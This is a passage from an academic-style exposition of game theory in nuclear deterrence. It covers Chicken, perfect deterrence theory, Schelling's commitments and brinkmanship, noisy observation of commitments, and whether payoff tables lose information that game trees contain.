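The defender's beliefs matter more if retaliation is the better response to one size of incursion but not the other. Suppose that retaliating against a small incursion gave the defender 2 instead of 0. The expected payoff from retaliating would then be 2(1 − *m*), where *m* is the probability the defender assigns to the incursion being large, and the defender would retaliate whenever *m* was at most 1/2. The threat could now deter, provided that a defender surprised by an incursion would think it at least as likely to be small as large.

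Kreps and Wilson do restrict what a player may believe after a surprise. They give every available move a positive probability, work out the beliefs by the ordinary rules of probability, and then let the probabilities of the unexpected moves shrink to zero. If the small incursion stays three times as likely as the large one as they shrink, *m* is 1/4. But their method doesn't fix that ratio, so in this game it allows any *m*. One might doubt the beliefs that support the threat, since the large incursion gives the attacker more than the small one if the defender concedes and the same if the defender retaliates.

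According to Hillas and Kohlberg, David Kreps and Garey Ramey showed in 1987 that the original justification for the restriction was fatally flawed, though later work found a more natural one. Van Damme thinks the main innovation was to make beliefs an explicit part of an equilibrium, which lets analysts argue about how plausible they are. This helps in analyzing threats, because a defender's claim that it would retaliate after an ambiguous attack depends on what it would believe the attack was, and a payoff table doesn't record that belief.

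### Nuclear deterrence as a game of Chicken

The same problem divides theorists of nuclear deterrence. The older school, which its critics call classical deterrence theory, often models deterrence as a game of Chicken. If we rank outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), each side gets 3 when both hold back and 1 when both fight. If only one side holds back, it gets 2 and the other gets 4.

Ranking war last for both sides seems natural, because almost nothing that two nuclear powers might quarrel over is worth a nuclear war. Chicken also explains why each side might try to look unable to back down, like a driver who throws the steering wheel out of the car. And since the cell in which both fight is not an equilibrium, the model fits the school's belief that nuclear war would most likely start by accident. Zagare's stronger claim in *Perfect Deterrence Theory*, that Chicken rules out rational conflict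 altogether, is true only of pure strategies. In the mixed equilibrium of Slantchev's crisis game, a version of Chicken, disaster occurs one time in 25.

The economist Thomas Schelling did the most to develop this approach. Zagare (2017) complains in *Explaining the Long Peace* that most strategic analysts came to think Schelling had said everything a game theorist could say about deterrence.

Zagare objects that Chicken can't explain the peace it was meant to explain. The cell in which both sides hold back is not an equilibrium, because either side could raise its payoff from 3 to 4 by defecting. Having the sides move in sequence doesn't help, because an attacker who moves first wins, as in Slantchev's game. Zagare argues that these rankings produce peace only if we assume that states are rational when they give in to threats and irrational when they make them.

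Zagare (2023) adds that an inconsistent theory can support almost any policy. Classical theorists have argued both for and against letting more states have nuclear weapons. Kenneth Waltz argued in 2012 that an Iranian bomb would nearly eliminate the possibility of an all-out war between Iran and Israel, while others who start from the same assumptions oppose letting Iran or any other state acquire nuclear weapons. This disagreement is weaker evidence of an inconsistent theory than it seems, because people who share a consistent theory can also disagree about policy if they disagree about the facts.

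### Perfect deterrence theory

Frank Zagare and Marc Kilgour set out an alternative in 2000, perfect deterrence theory, named after Selten's perfectness. It drops the assumption that war is everyone's worst outcome. A side's threat is *credible* if that side would rather fight than give in, and *capable* if the other side would rather keep the status quo than have a war. The theory works out what follows when each property holds or fails.

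One of its trees, the Unilateral Deterrence Game, has three moves. The attacker first decides whether to make a demand. If it doesn't, the status quo continues. If it does, the defender either concedes or resists. If the defender resists, the attacker either backs down or holds firm, and holding firm leads to war. The defender likes the status quo best, and the attacker likes a concession best.

Backward induction gives a different answer for each combination of preferences:

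| Preferences | Attacker's last move | Defender's reply to a demand | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side would rather fight than give in | Back down | Resist | No demand |
| Only the attacker would rather fight than give in | Hold firm | Concede | Demand, then concession |
| Both would rather fight than give in, and the attacker prefers the status quo to war | Hold firm | Resist | No demand |
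| Both would rather fight than give in, and the attacker prefers war to the status quo | Hold firm | Resist | War |

The last case shows that a credible threat by the defender is not enough to deter, and in the first case it isn't necessary either. There, the defender can safely resist because it knows the attacker will back down, and the attacker makes no demand because it would rather keep the status quo than retreat in public. Zagare concludes that analysts have paid too much attention to the defender's threat and too little to the attacker's.

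In that first case, war is the worst outcome for both sides, yet deterrence succeeds and every choice is rational. This challenges an argument made by critics of Chicken. Quackenbush, who favours perfect deterrence theory, writes that deterrence could never succeed if conflict were always the worst outcome, because a state under attack would always capitulate. That is true in a two-move tree, where the defender moves last, but not in Zagare and Kilgour's own three-move tree, where the attacker has a last chance to retreat. Which tree fits depends on whether the attacker can reverse the hostile act. It can withdraw a demand or turn its ships around, but it cannot take back a missile strike.

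The success in the first case, however, depends on the defender trusting the attacker to be rational at the next move, even though the attacker has already departed from the solution. The defender decides whether to resist only after the attacker has made a demand, and according to the solution a rational attacker wouldn't have made one. A defender who has just seen the attacker do something inexplicable may reasonably fear that it will also hold firm. Hillas and Kohlberg cite several theorists, among them Kaushik Basu and Philip Reny, who criticize backward induction for this reason. The two-move threat game doesn't have this weakness, because the defender's choice ends the game and the defender doesn't have to judge whether the attacker is rational.

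The threat game shows why the two schools also disagree about how terrible a threat should be. Suppose that each side loses *c* in a war instead of 1000, while the defender still loses 1 by conceding. In the payoff table, a retaliation probability of 1/(1 + *c*) is enough to deter, so a larger *c* seems to make deterrence easier. In the tree, however, the defender will retaliate only if *c* is below 1, so a larger *c* can leave the defender unwilling to carry out the threat.

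According to Zagare, classical theorists mostly favour an "overkill" capability and oppose large arms reductions, whereas perfect deterrence theory supports minimum deterrence, a threat harmful enough to deter but not so harmful that nobody believes it. The theory doesn't specify when a real arsenal becomes too destructive for its threat to be believed, which depends on how much harm each government would accept rather than concede.

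The critics accept that nuclear retaliation is sometimes credible. Quackenbush finds it hard to imagine a leader who would do nothing after a massive nuclear attack, and concludes that the preferences in Chicken are wrong for the case the game is supposed to describe. This seems plausible for an attack that destroys the defender's cities, but less so for a limited attack on a distant ally, when the defender still has a great deal to lose. Much of the classical literature is about threats to retaliate for limited attacks of that kind.

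### How the older school replies

One of classical theorists' two main answers is that the defender can commit itself irrevocably to retaliate, for instance by destroying its own means of retreat. Quackenbush objects that the resulting equilibrium is not subgame perfect, since a defender under attack would still rather concede. But if the commitment is irrevocable, the defender can no longer concede, and a game tree that includes that option describes a different game. Rasmusen recommends adding the commitment to the tree as an earlier move. The modeller must then also specify which actions a player can commit to, whereas accepting every Nash equilibrium lets players commit to anything. The remaining question is whether governments can bind themselves this way in practice.

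The other answer is Schelling's "threat that leaves something to chance". The defender threatens to take a step that might lead to war, rather than threatening to start one, which it would never choose to do.

Adding one move to the threat game illustrates the idea. Suppose the defender can answer an attack by ordering a dangerous alert, which will set off the war with probability *r* unless the attacker withdraws first. If the attacker withdraws, the defender gets 0 and the attacker gets slightly less than 0 for having retreated in public. If the attacker stays, its expected payoff is 1 − 1001*r*, which is about −1 when *r* is 1/500, so it would withdraw. The defender therefore orders the alert, since that gives it 0 and conceding gives it −1. The attacker foresees this and doesn't attack.

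Every choice here is rational when it is made, even though neither side would ever choose war. The threshold is again 1/1001, but it is now the smallest risk of war that will make the attacker withdraw, and war would start by chance rather than by the defender's choice. The defender still has to commit itself, but only to this small risk. It must be unable to call off the alert if the attacker stays, because by then it would want to.

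The political scientist Robert Powell developed the idea formally and showed that the older approach can satisfy Selten's criterion. Quackenbush reports that Powell's equilibrium is perfect, and Zagare concedes that Powell's analysis meets the criterion, though he sees other problems with it. According to *Nuclear Deterrence Theory* (2011), an online review of Powell's 1990 book, Powell also studies limited retaliation, in which the defender threatens a smaller punishment that it would be more willing to inflict. The two schools now differ more about what states want than about how to solve a game. Perfect deterrence theory allows for states that prefer war to giving in, while Powell keeps war as the worst outcome and adds risk.

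Quackenbush's remaining objection to threats that leave something to chance is historical. Such threats work only if wars can start by accident, and the standard example is the outbreak of the First World War. The historian Marc Trachtenberg examined the July crisis of 1914 and found little basis for the claim that events had slipped out of control. Quackenbush infers that these threats are not credible.

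The inference is too strong. If governments chose war deliberately in 1914, the older school has lost its best example, but the attacker in the threat game needs to fear only a risk of about one in a thousand. Even several dozen crises could not show that the risk is lower than that. The same uncertainty makes it hard for a defender to know how much danger it is creating. An alert that it believes carries a risk of 1/500 might carry a much larger one.

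## What changes when one side can commit first and be seen to do so?

In the threat game, the defender's threat is empty because the defender can still concede after an attack. The result changes if the defender can give up that option beforehand and let the attacker see that it has done so. Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, worked out how players do this and what they gain by it.

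A player can commit to an action unconditionally, or it can make a threat by committing to a response that depends on what the other side does. Schelling calls a threat "a commitment to a strategy for second move". He uses the word only for responses that the player would rather not carry out. A player that would want to respond that way anyway is only giving a warning.

Suppose the defender in Slantchev's crisis game can bind itself to a plan that the attacker sees before moving. If the defender binds itself to escalate no matter what, the attacker gets −5 by escalating and −1 by holding back, so it holds back and the defender gets 1. If the defender binds itself to escalate only if the attacker does, the attacker again holds back, but the defender gets 0. So the defender does better with the unconditional commitment than with the threat. In the threat game, by contrast, the defender has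 nothing to do unless the attacker attacks, so it can only bind itself to a response.

A promise also commits a player to a response, but one that the other side welcomes. Some threats work only when paired with a promise. In one of Schelling's games, the threatened player gets 1 if it defies the threat but 0 if it complies, because the threatener would exploit its compliance. It complies only if the threatener also promises not to, which raises the payoff from complying to 4. Similarly, a threat to destroy a country can deter it only if the country expects to be spared if it complies. Slantchev points out that a player takes a loss on a threat when it fails but on a promise when it succeeds.

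### A tree with three stages

To model a binding threat, we have to add a stage to the threat game. The defender first decides whether to commit itself, the attacker sees this and decides whether to attack, and the defender then responds to any attack. Suppose that committing means attaching a penalty *k* to conceding, such as a public humiliation. The payoffs after an attack, with the defender's first, are:

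| Defender's earlier move | Retaliate | Concede | Attacker's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No commitment | −1000, −1000 | −1, 1 | Attack |
| Commitment with penalty *k* | −1000, −1000 | −1 − *k*, 1 | Refrain if *k* is above 999 |

The commitment changes only the defender's payoff from conceding, but that is enough to reverse the result. With a penalty of 1500, the defender would rather retaliate than concede, so the attacker does not attack and the defender gets 0 instead of −1. With a penalty of 500, the defender would still concede after an attack and would end up with −501, so a defender who could arrange only the smaller penalty would do better not to commit.

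Schelling describes commitments, threats and promises as moves by which a player visibly and irreversibly lowers some of its own payoffs. A player can therefore gain an advantage by making some of its own outcomes worse and none better. He credits Daniel Ellsberg with reaching the same formulation independently.

Removing an option has the same effect as attaching an enormous penalty to it. In a lecture on credible commitments, Slantchev takes the version of the crisis game in which neither side sees the other's choice and lets one side burn its bridges beforehand, which leaves it unable to back down. The other side sees this and holds back, so the committed side gets a payoff of 1. Had that side left its bridges intact and the two sides played the mixed equilibrium, its expected payoff would have been −0.2.

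A player can also hand the last decision to someone else. Schelling mentions proposals to give European governments nuclear weapons. Supporters argued, in part, that those governments might be more willing than the United States to retaliate. In the game tree, a different player with different payoffs then moves last.

A player can also leave the other side with the last chance to avert disaster. Slantchev's simplified tree of the 1962 Cuban missile crisis starts with the United States choosing between military action and a blockade. After military action, the Soviet Union would fight, because giving in to a direct attack would be worse for it than a limited war over Cuba. After a blockade, the Soviet Union chooses not to run it, because it knows that the United States would then rather fight than give way.

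These examples involve complete commitments, but governments can often rule out only some of their options. Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier (2022), in *The Limits of Limited Commitment*, study a leader that can restrict itself only to certain sets of actions. If those sets divide its options into separate ranges, such as low, medium and high, the leader's payoff lies between its payoffs in the simultaneous game and under full commitment. With other kinds of sets, the leader can do worse than in any equilibrium of the simultaneous game.

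### What Schelling said about payoff tables

Schelling tested whether a payoff table could represent these moves. He started from a two-by-two game, with Row's payoff first:

| Row | Column plays I | Column plays II |
|---|---|---|
| i | 2, 5 | 1, 0 |
| ii | 0, 1 | 5, 2 |

Column moves first, and Row sees the move before choosing. Without a commitment, Column plays I, Row replies with i, and Row gets 2. But suppose Row can first attach a penalty of 5 to one of its own actions. If Row penalises i, it will play ii whatever Column does. Column then prefers II, which gives it 2 instead of 1, and Row gets 5.

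Schelling counted each side's complete plans to put the whole game in a table. Row can commit to i, commit to ii or make no commitment, and for each of these it has four ways of replying to Column, which makes 12 plans. Column chooses between two moves for each of Row's three options, which makes eight plans. Schelling repeatedly deleted dominated plans from the 12-by-8 table until he reached the same answer as the tree gives, and he noted that the deletions correspond to the steps of backward induction.

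Even so, he thought such tables were the wrong way to study threats. A table leaves out the timing of the moves, the communication between the players and the means of enforcing a commitment, and he warned that "too abstract a model will miss them". The table can also become too large to use. If the players start with a three-by-three game and each has one chance to commit beforehand, it can have more than 10¹⁰⁰ columns.

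Schelling's example supports a narrower conclusion than his warning. The large table gave the right answer, but only because he had decided who could commit, when and at what penalty before he built it. The two-by-two table has two pure equilibria, at (2, 5) and (5, 2), but contains none of that information, including whether Row can bind itself.

### Threats that leave something to chance

The drawback of committing to certain retaliation is that the defender must carry it out if the attacker misjudges the situation. A threat that leaves something to chance is less drastic. Schelling thought the risk of war behind such a threat could come from false alarms, misunderstandings, or officers acting on delegated authority, none of which a government fully controls in a crisis. He saw limited war as a threat of this kind too, because fighting a small war makes a large one more likely.

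His idealised version is a black box containing a roulette wheel. The wheel spins once a day and starts a total war if it lands on a particular number. The side that set it going can't stop it until the other side complies. If the daily risk is 1 per cent, the chance of war within 30 days is about 26 per cent. The box is useful for forcing an opponent to undo something it has already done, because a small daily risk gives the opponent time to comply. Setting off a certain disaster would be pointless.

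Schelling described the brink of war as a curved slope that gets steeper, where anyone might slip, rather than a cliff edge from which someone decides whether to jump. Powell turned this idea into a formal model of brinkmanship, in which each side in turn decides whether to back down or accept a further risk of disaster. *Some introductory notes on game theory*, an appendix to his 1990 book, uses the model as an example of an extensive-form game. The appendix also gives a payoff table for Chicken, where neither side sees the other's move, whereas in brinkmanship each side responds to the other's previous move.

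A short ladder of risks shows how much depends on the sequence. Suppose that a side that backs down gets −1 and its opponent gets 1, and that a disaster gives both −5. The attacker moves first, and each step is riskier than the last:

| Step | Side to move | Risk of disaster | Expected payoff if the other side then backs down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Attacker | 10% | 0.4 |
| 2 | Defender | 20% | −0.2 |
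| 3 | Attacker | 30% | −0.8 |
| 4 | Defender | 40% | −1.4 |

The defender would not take step 4, since it would prefer to back down and get −1. The attacker would take step 3, knowing that the defender would then back down. At step 2, the defender can foresee that going on would mean running a 20 per cent risk, then a 30 per cent risk, and still having to back down, so it backs down straight away. The attacker therefore takes step 1 and wins, unless the 10 per cent risk at that step ends in disaster.

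If the defender moved first, the same reasoning would make the defender the winner. Both sides would accept the same risk, up to one in three, rather than back down, so the winner is the side whose turn it is at the last step either would take.

Order matters less if one side has more to lose by backing down. If the defender got −2 instead of −1 for giving way, it would accept a risk of up to one in two, so it would take step 4. The attacker would refuse a fifth step with a 50 per cent risk, so it backs down at the start. With these numbers, the defender wins whichever side moves first.

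### When the other side might misread the commitment

So far the other side has always seen the commitment perfectly. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, asked what happens if it sees the leader's move with a slight chance of error. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, gives the payoffs of his example, with the leader's first:

| Leader | Follower plays S | Follower plays C |
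|---|---|---|
| S | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| C | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

The leader gets more from C than from S whatever the follower does, while the follower does best by matching the leader. If they choose simultaneously, both play C and the leader gets 4. If the follower sees the leader's move before choosing, the follower will match it, so the leader plays S and gets 5.

Suppose the follower receives a report of the leader's move that is right 99 per cent of the time. If the follower is certain that the leader will play S, it treats any report of C as a mistake and still plays S. But then the leader can get 6 by switching to C, so the leader cannot play S for certain in equilibrium. The only pure equilibrium is the one from the simultaneous game. The same argument holds if the report is wrong one time in a million. Bagwell concluded that even slight noise eliminates the first mover's advantage.

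In *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, van Damme and Hurkens (1997) replied that Bagwell's conclusion depends on ignoring mixed strategies. When the error is small, his game also has a mixed equilibrium close to the outcome with perfect observation. With 99 per cent accuracy, the leader plays S with probability 0.99. The follower always plays S after a report of S, and plays S about 49 per cent of the time after a report of C. A report of C is then as likely to be wrong as right, so the follower is willing to randomise, and its replies of C leave the leader nothing to gain by playing C more often. The leader's expected payoff is about 4.99. Turocy finds that such an equilibrium exists as long as the report is right at least three-quarters of the time.

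In a third equilibrium, the leader plays S only 1 per cent of the time. Van Damme and Hurkens proposed a theory for choosing among the three, and it selects the one close to full commitment. But when Schlag and Oechssler (2000) analysed the noisy game using many models of learning and evolution, almost all of the models allowed the outcome in which the leader has no advantage, and often that was the only outcome they selected.

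Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, had students at Humboldt University in Berlin play a similar game. In the three main sessions, 20 leaders and 20 followers played five rounds for money, with a new opponent each time. The reports of the leader's move were right 100, 99 or 90 per cent of the time. Another 22 students played ten rounds with reports that were 90 per cent accurate.

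| Accuracy of the report | Leaders choosing S in the first round | Leaders choosing S in the last round |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 99% | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| 90%, five rounds | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 90%, ten rounds | 3 of 11 | 9 of 11 |

Inexperienced leaders were wary of committing when the reports were often wrong, but most learned to commit. In the noisy games, followers who received a report of S replied with C in only 16 of 212 cases.

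This is good evidence against Bagwell's prediction for experienced players, but weaker evidence for the mixed equilibrium. Huck and Müller say that followers tended to treat the report as the leader's actual move, which would be enough to make commitment worthwhile. There were too few reports of C to tell whether followers were randomising after them.

Errors also matter more in a deterrence problem than in the experiment. Suppose again that a defender can install an automatic retaliation system at a small cost *c*, and that an inspector tells the attacker whether the system exists but is wrong with probability *e*. The system does most good if the attacker attacks exactly when the inspector reports that there isn't one. Even then, the defender expects −*c* − 1000*e* if it installs the system and −(1 − *e*) if it doesn't. Installing it is worthwhile only if 1001*e* is less than 1 − *c*, so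 the inspector can be wrong at most about once in a thousand times. An error rate of 1 per cent, which hardly mattered in the laboratory, would destroy the value of this commitment because one mistaken attack does so much damage.

The attacker may also have to pay to find out what the defender has done. According to *The Fragility of Commitment* (Morgan and Várdy, 2013), even a small cost of looking reduces equilibrium payoffs in many standard games to what they would be if the leader's move were hidden. A follower who is sure what the leader has done has no reason to pay to look, and without being observed the leader has no reason to commit. As in the noisy game, the value of commitment returns if the players are less than fully rational. *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous* (Pelosse, 2024) gets a different result by letting the follower choose how precise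 a report to buy. That game has a mixed equilibrium that fully preserves the value of commitment. The result therefore depends on what the follower can buy, so a modeller needs to specify that as well as stating that observation is costly.

### When both sides can commit

If both sides can bind themselves, the winner is usually the one that does so first and makes the other side aware of it. Schelling discusses a 1957 newspaper report about striking Japanese railway workers who sat down on the tracks. An engineer could set the throttle to a slow forward speed and climb down from the cab in full view, so that the strikers would have to get out of the way. The strikers could stop him from doing this by first locking themselves to the tracks and throwing away the key, provided that he learned of it before leaving the cab. If each side acted before noticing what the other had done, nobody could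 prevent a disaster.

We can use Slantchev's crisis game to work out how dangerous this is. Suppose that both sides can commit irrevocably to standing firm, that they decide simultaneously, and that each then sees what the other did. If only one side commits, it gets 1 and the other gets −1. If both commit, each gets −5. If neither does, they play the original game, and each expects −0.2 in its mixed equilibrium. The decision about commitment is therefore itself a game of Chicken. In its mixed equilibrium, each side commits with probability 3/13, and the total probability of disaster is 1/13, or about 7.7 per cent, compared with 4 per cent when neither side can commit. Each side's expected payoff also falls, from −0.2 to about −0.38, although either side would gain a great deal if it alone could commit.

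The winner can also depend on how strongly each side can bind itself. In another of Schelling's games, both players get 1 if neither makes a threat. If Row's threat works, Row gets 5 and Column gets 0. If Column's works, Column gets 3 and Row gets 0. To make its threat believable, Row needs a penalty of more than 3 for failing to carry it out, while Column needs one of more than 4. If the largest available penalty is below 3, neither can make a believable threat. If it is between 3 and 4, only Row can, so Row wins. If it is above 4, whoever threatens first wins.

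In that last case, and in the crisis game, a modeller who doesn't know which side commits first can't predict the outcome from the payoffs alone. Deterrence succeeds if the defender commits first, but the defender gives way if the attacker does. Even if the modeller solves the game correctly, choosing who moves first decides who wins. Justifying that choice requires evidence about how quickly each side can bind itself, whether it can still back out, and when the other side finds out. Without such evidence, it is safer to solve the game in both orders and also with simultaneous commitments, because only the simultaneous version includes the possibility that both sides commit themselves to disaster.

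## Does the table lose anything that the tree contains?

A table of single actions loses some of what the tree contains, since it has no row for a plan such as "escalate only if the attacker does". A table of complete plans does have such rows, and game theorists disagree about whether it loses anything. For the threat game, that table has an equilibrium in which an empty threat deters, but backward induction in the tree rules out that equilibrium. So either the tree contains something that the table lacks, or the Nash condition doesn't use all the information in the table.

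Von Neumann and Morgenstern thought the table was enough. Kohlberg and Mertens (1986), in *On the Strategic Stability of Equilibria*, turned this view into a requirement called invariance, which says roughly that two trees with the same reduced normal form should have the same solutions. The reduced normal form is the payoff table after merging strategies that always give the same payoffs. Hillas and Kohlberg defend invariance by arguing that players who plan in advance can consider anything that would influence them later, and that each consideration affects their incentives just as it would during play. They accept that games have an order of moves and that backward induction is a valid way to reason about it. They claim only that players can do this reasoning before the game starts.

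Selten held that reducing a tree to a table loses information, and he and Harsanyi also insisted on working with the tree in their 1988 book on choosing among equilibria. On this view, an equilibrium can be unreasonable in a tree but reasonable in a game with the same table where the players submit complete plans simultaneously.

Suppose the defender in the threat game must write sealed orders before it knows whether an attack will come. If the table is enough, the defender should write the order it would give if attacked, which is to concede. But if the defender is certain that no attack will come, both orders give it the same expected payoff, so those who think the table is enough need another reason for it to write "concede".

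### Trees that share a table

Very different trees can have the same reduced normal form. In *Equivalence of Games in Extensive Form*, a RAND Corporation memorandum, Thompson (1952) described four simple transformations that are enough to turn any finite tree into any other with the same reduced normal form.

- Coalescing merges two consecutive decisions by the same player. An attacker who decides whether to attack and then how to attack becomes one who picks from a single list of refraining, attacking by land and attacking by sea.
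- Interchange swaps the order of two decisions when the player who moves later can't see the earlier choice.
- The addition of a superfluous move gives a player a decision that can't affect the outcome, at a point the player can't tell apart from one where its decision does matter.
- Inflation–deflation adds or removes a distinction between points that a player could work out from its own earlier choice.

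Adding a superfluous move changes the conclusion about the threat game, though all four changes look harmless. Suppose we also give the defender a decision after "refrain", with payoffs of (0, 0) whatever it chooses, and put this decision in the same information set as the one after an attack. The defender now chooses without knowing whether an attack has occurred, although its choice affects the payoffs only if one has.

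The payoff table is the same as before. But the tree no longer has a subgame that starts after an attack, so "retaliate, refrain" is now subgame perfect. It is even a sequential equilibrium, because a defender who expects the attacker to refrain believes that no attack has occurred, in which case both options give 0.

If the two trees describe the same strategic problem, the results of subgame perfection and sequential equilibrium depend on how the modeller drew it. Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger, in *Reduced Normal Forms Are Not Extensive Forms*, write that every known refinement of Nash equilibrium defined on the tree has this weakness. Someone who thinks the trees differ can reply that the original tree is the only one in which the defender ever has to act knowing that the attack is real.

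One of the transformations, inflation–deflation, is controversial. It can turn a tree in which a player remembers its own earlier move into one that, taken literally, describes a player who has forgotten it. Elmes and Reny (1994), in *On the Strategic Equivalence of Extensive Form Games*, argue that this changes the game's strategic features. But they also show that the transformation is unnecessary if players remember what they knew and did, because two of the other transformations and a modified version of the third can convert any such finite tree to its reduced normal form. So rejecting inflation–deflation doesn't by itself defeat the case for the table.

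### One decision or two

Coalescing can change the prediction even when every end point has its own payoffs. Hillas and Kohlberg show this with a pair of trees, which we can recast as another incursion game. The attacker can refrain or make a small or a large incursion, and the defender sees that there has been an incursion but not its size. With the defender's payoff first:

| Defender's plan | Attacker refrains | Small incursion | Large incursion |
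|---|---|---|---|
| Retaliate | 5, 3 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |
| Concede | 5, 3 | 1, 4 | 0, 2 |

The defender wants to concede to a small incursion and retaliate against a large one. If the attacker chooses between refraining, a small incursion and a large incursion in a single decision, there is a sequential equilibrium in which it refrains and the defender plans to retaliate. Retaliating makes sense if the defender would believe that an unexpected incursion was large with probability at least 1/2, and sequential equilibrium allows that belief.

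In the other tree, the attacker first decides whether to make an incursion and then chooses its size. Once it has decided to go in, a small incursion is better for it whatever the defender does. It gets 2 instead of 1 if the defender retaliates, and 4 instead of 2 if the defender concedes. The defender must therefore expect a small incursion and concede. The attacker then gets 4 by going in and 3 by refraining, so it does not refrain in any sequential equilibrium of this tree.

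In the second tree, nobody else moves between the attacker's two decisions, and the attacker learns nothing new. A government that approves an operation on Monday and picks its size on Tuesday seems to face the same problem as one that does both at once, so it would be odd if only the government that does both at once could be deterred. This is a good reason to distrust the belief that supports deterrence in the one-decision tree, but not the table, which shows that a small incursion is always better for the attacker than a large one.

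### A safe payoff or a contest

Hillas and Kohlberg's game in which player 1 either takes a safe 5 or enters a contest makes a stronger case for the tree, because it has no dominated plans to delete. In the contest, player 1 chooses up or down while player 2 chooses left, centre or right, and neither sees the other's choice. With player 1's payoff first, the table for the whole game is:

| Player 1's plan | Left | Centre | Right |
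|---|---|---|---|
| Stay out | 5, 4 | 5, 4 | 5, 4 |
| Enter, then up | 8, 5 | 0, 0 | 6, 3 |
| Enter, then down | 0, 0 | 7, 6 | 6, 3 |

We can solve the tree by starting with the contest. "Up, left" is an equilibrium in the contest because switching would cut player 1's payoff from 8 to 0 and would not raise player 2's above 5. "Down, centre" is also an equilibrium, for similar reasons, and gives player 1 a payoff of 7.

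In the remaining equilibria, player 2 chooses right and player 1 randomises between up and down. Player 1 gets 6 either way, so it is willing to randomise. If it chooses up with probability *p*, player 2 gets 5*p* from left, 6(1 − *p*) from centre and 3 from right. Right is therefore a best reply when *p* is between 0.5 and 0.6.

Player 2 can't mix left and centre in an equilibrium of the contest. The two give it equal payoffs only when *p* is 6/11, and that payoff is about 2.73, less than the 3 it gets from right. So player 1 gets 8, 7 or 6 in every equilibrium of the contest. All of these are more than 5, so player 1 should enter.

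The full table also has equilibria in which player 1 stays out. Suppose player 2 plans to mix left and centre equally. Entering would then give player 1 an expected payoff of 4 from up or 3.5 from down, so player 1 stays out. The plan does not lower player 2's payoff because the contest never takes place. The same holds for any mix of left and centre in which the probability of left is between 2/7 and 5/8.

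According to Hillas and Kohlberg, Selten's position implies that the tree and the table are fundamentally different games. The safe outcome can't be sustained in the tree, but it might be reasonable if the players really chose complete plans simultaneously.

### Proper equilibrium

In 1978, Roger Myerson proposed a test that uses only the table. It assumes that players might make mistakes but are much less likely to make serious ones. In an *ε*-proper equilibrium, every player gives every strategy some positive probability. If one strategy is strictly worse for a player than another, given what the others are doing, the player uses the worse one at most *ε* times as often as the better one. A proper equilibrium is a limit of *ε*-proper equilibria as *ε* shrinks to zero.

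This removes the safe outcome from the contest game. Suppose player 1 almost always stays out but sometimes enters by mistake. Staying out is best for player 1 only if player 2 chooses both left and centre with substantial probability, so both must be among player 2's best plans. They are equally good only if player 1 chooses up in 6/11 of its mistaken entries. But then right is better than both, so a proper equilibrium would have to give left and centre almost no probability. If player 2 chose right instead, player 1 would enter to get 6.

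The argument works for any small mistakes that include both ways of entering, even if mistakes that lower a player's payoff more are no rarer than others. It works because player 2's equal mix is weakly dominated, even though no single plan is. Right gives player 2 at least as much as the mix against every plan of player 1, and 3 instead of 2.5 when player 1 enters and chooses up. The table therefore contains what an analyst needs to reject the safe outcome, but an analyst who deletes only dominated plans will miss it.

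The ranking of mistakes matters in the incursion game. If mistakes could occur in any proportion, the attacker might make a large incursion by mistake more often than a small one, and the defender would be right to plan retaliation. But a large incursion is worse for the attacker than a small one whatever the defender does, so in an *ε*-proper equilibrium it happens at most *ε* times as often. The defender then prefers to concede, and the attacker makes a small incursion. The table gives the same answer as the tree with two decisions, whichever tree the modeller drew.

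One could object that a blunder in a crisis doesn't become a thousand times less likely just because its consequences are worse. A garbled order might as easily launch a large operation as a small one. In this game, though, the conclusion requires only that a small incursion be the more likely of the two mistakes. The objection has more force in games where the conclusion depends on very large differences in likelihood.

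### Van Damme's theorem

Eric van Damme proved in *A relation between perfect equilibria in extensive form games and proper equilibria* (1984) that every proper equilibrium of a payoff table induces a quasi-perfect equilibrium in every tree with that table.

In a quasi-perfect equilibrium, each player makes the best choice at every information set, assuming that the other players might make small mistakes but that the player itself will make no further mistakes. Every quasi-perfect equilibrium is also sequential, so a proper equilibrium found in the table passes this test of backward induction in every tree that produces that table.

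Selten's perfect equilibrium of 1975 differs in that its players also allow for their own future mistakes. Hillas and Kohlberg describe an example by Mertens that shows how odd this can be. Two people agree about what a decision should be and vote on who should make it. If each votes for the other, the right decision is made automatically. If each votes for themselves, a coin toss determines who decides. A wrong decision is bad for both but slightly worse for the one who made it.

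In the only equilibrium that avoids weakly dominated strategies, each player votes for themselves and then chooses correctly. But in every perfect equilibrium, at least one player votes for the other with certainty, because a player who is at least as likely as the other to make a mistake would rather not be in charge. In a quasi-perfect equilibrium, players trust themselves to carry out their own plans.

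The converse of van Damme's theorem is false. In the incursion game, "retaliate, refrain" is quasi-perfect in the tree with one decision, but it isn't proper. Even an equilibrium that is quasi-perfect in every tree with a given table need not be proper. Hillas and Kohlberg once conjectured that it must be, then found a counterexample. The equilibrium must be proper, however, if a single sequence of vanishing mistakes supports it in all the trees.

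The theorem largely supports the view that the table is enough. Every finite game has a proper equilibrium, so an analyst who knows only the table can always find a prediction that survives backward induction in every tree with that table. However, the analyst will miss equilibria that survive in only some of those trees. This is a loss only if one thinks the differences between the trees matter.

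The result also assumes ordinary numerical payoffs. Some players might instead have lexicographic preferences, like a government that puts honour first and considers casualties only to break ties. A game between such players may have no proper equilibrium, and two trees with the same table may have no sequential equilibrium in common. Antonio Quesada's *The normal form is not sufficient* disputes the traditional principle itself, but these lexicographic cases are a limited objection to it, since most models of deterrence use numerical payoffs.

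### Can one recover the tree?

In *Extensive Form Reasoning in Normal Form Games*, Swinkels, Mailath and Samuelson (1993) showed how to look for subgames in a table, which van Damme's theorem doesn't cover. They used a property they call strategic independence, which roughly means that a player can change what it would do in one part of the game without changing its plan for the rest.

In the contest game, player 2's three plans give the same payoffs when player 1 stays out, so the choice among them matters only if player 1 enters. The six cells in which player 1 enters therefore form a subgame of the table, and one can require equilibrium inside it. Likewise, the defender's two plans in the threat game give the same payoffs when the attacker refrains, so the column for an attack is a subgame. In its only equilibrium the defender concedes, which rules out the empty threat even in the tree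 where the defender can't see the attack.

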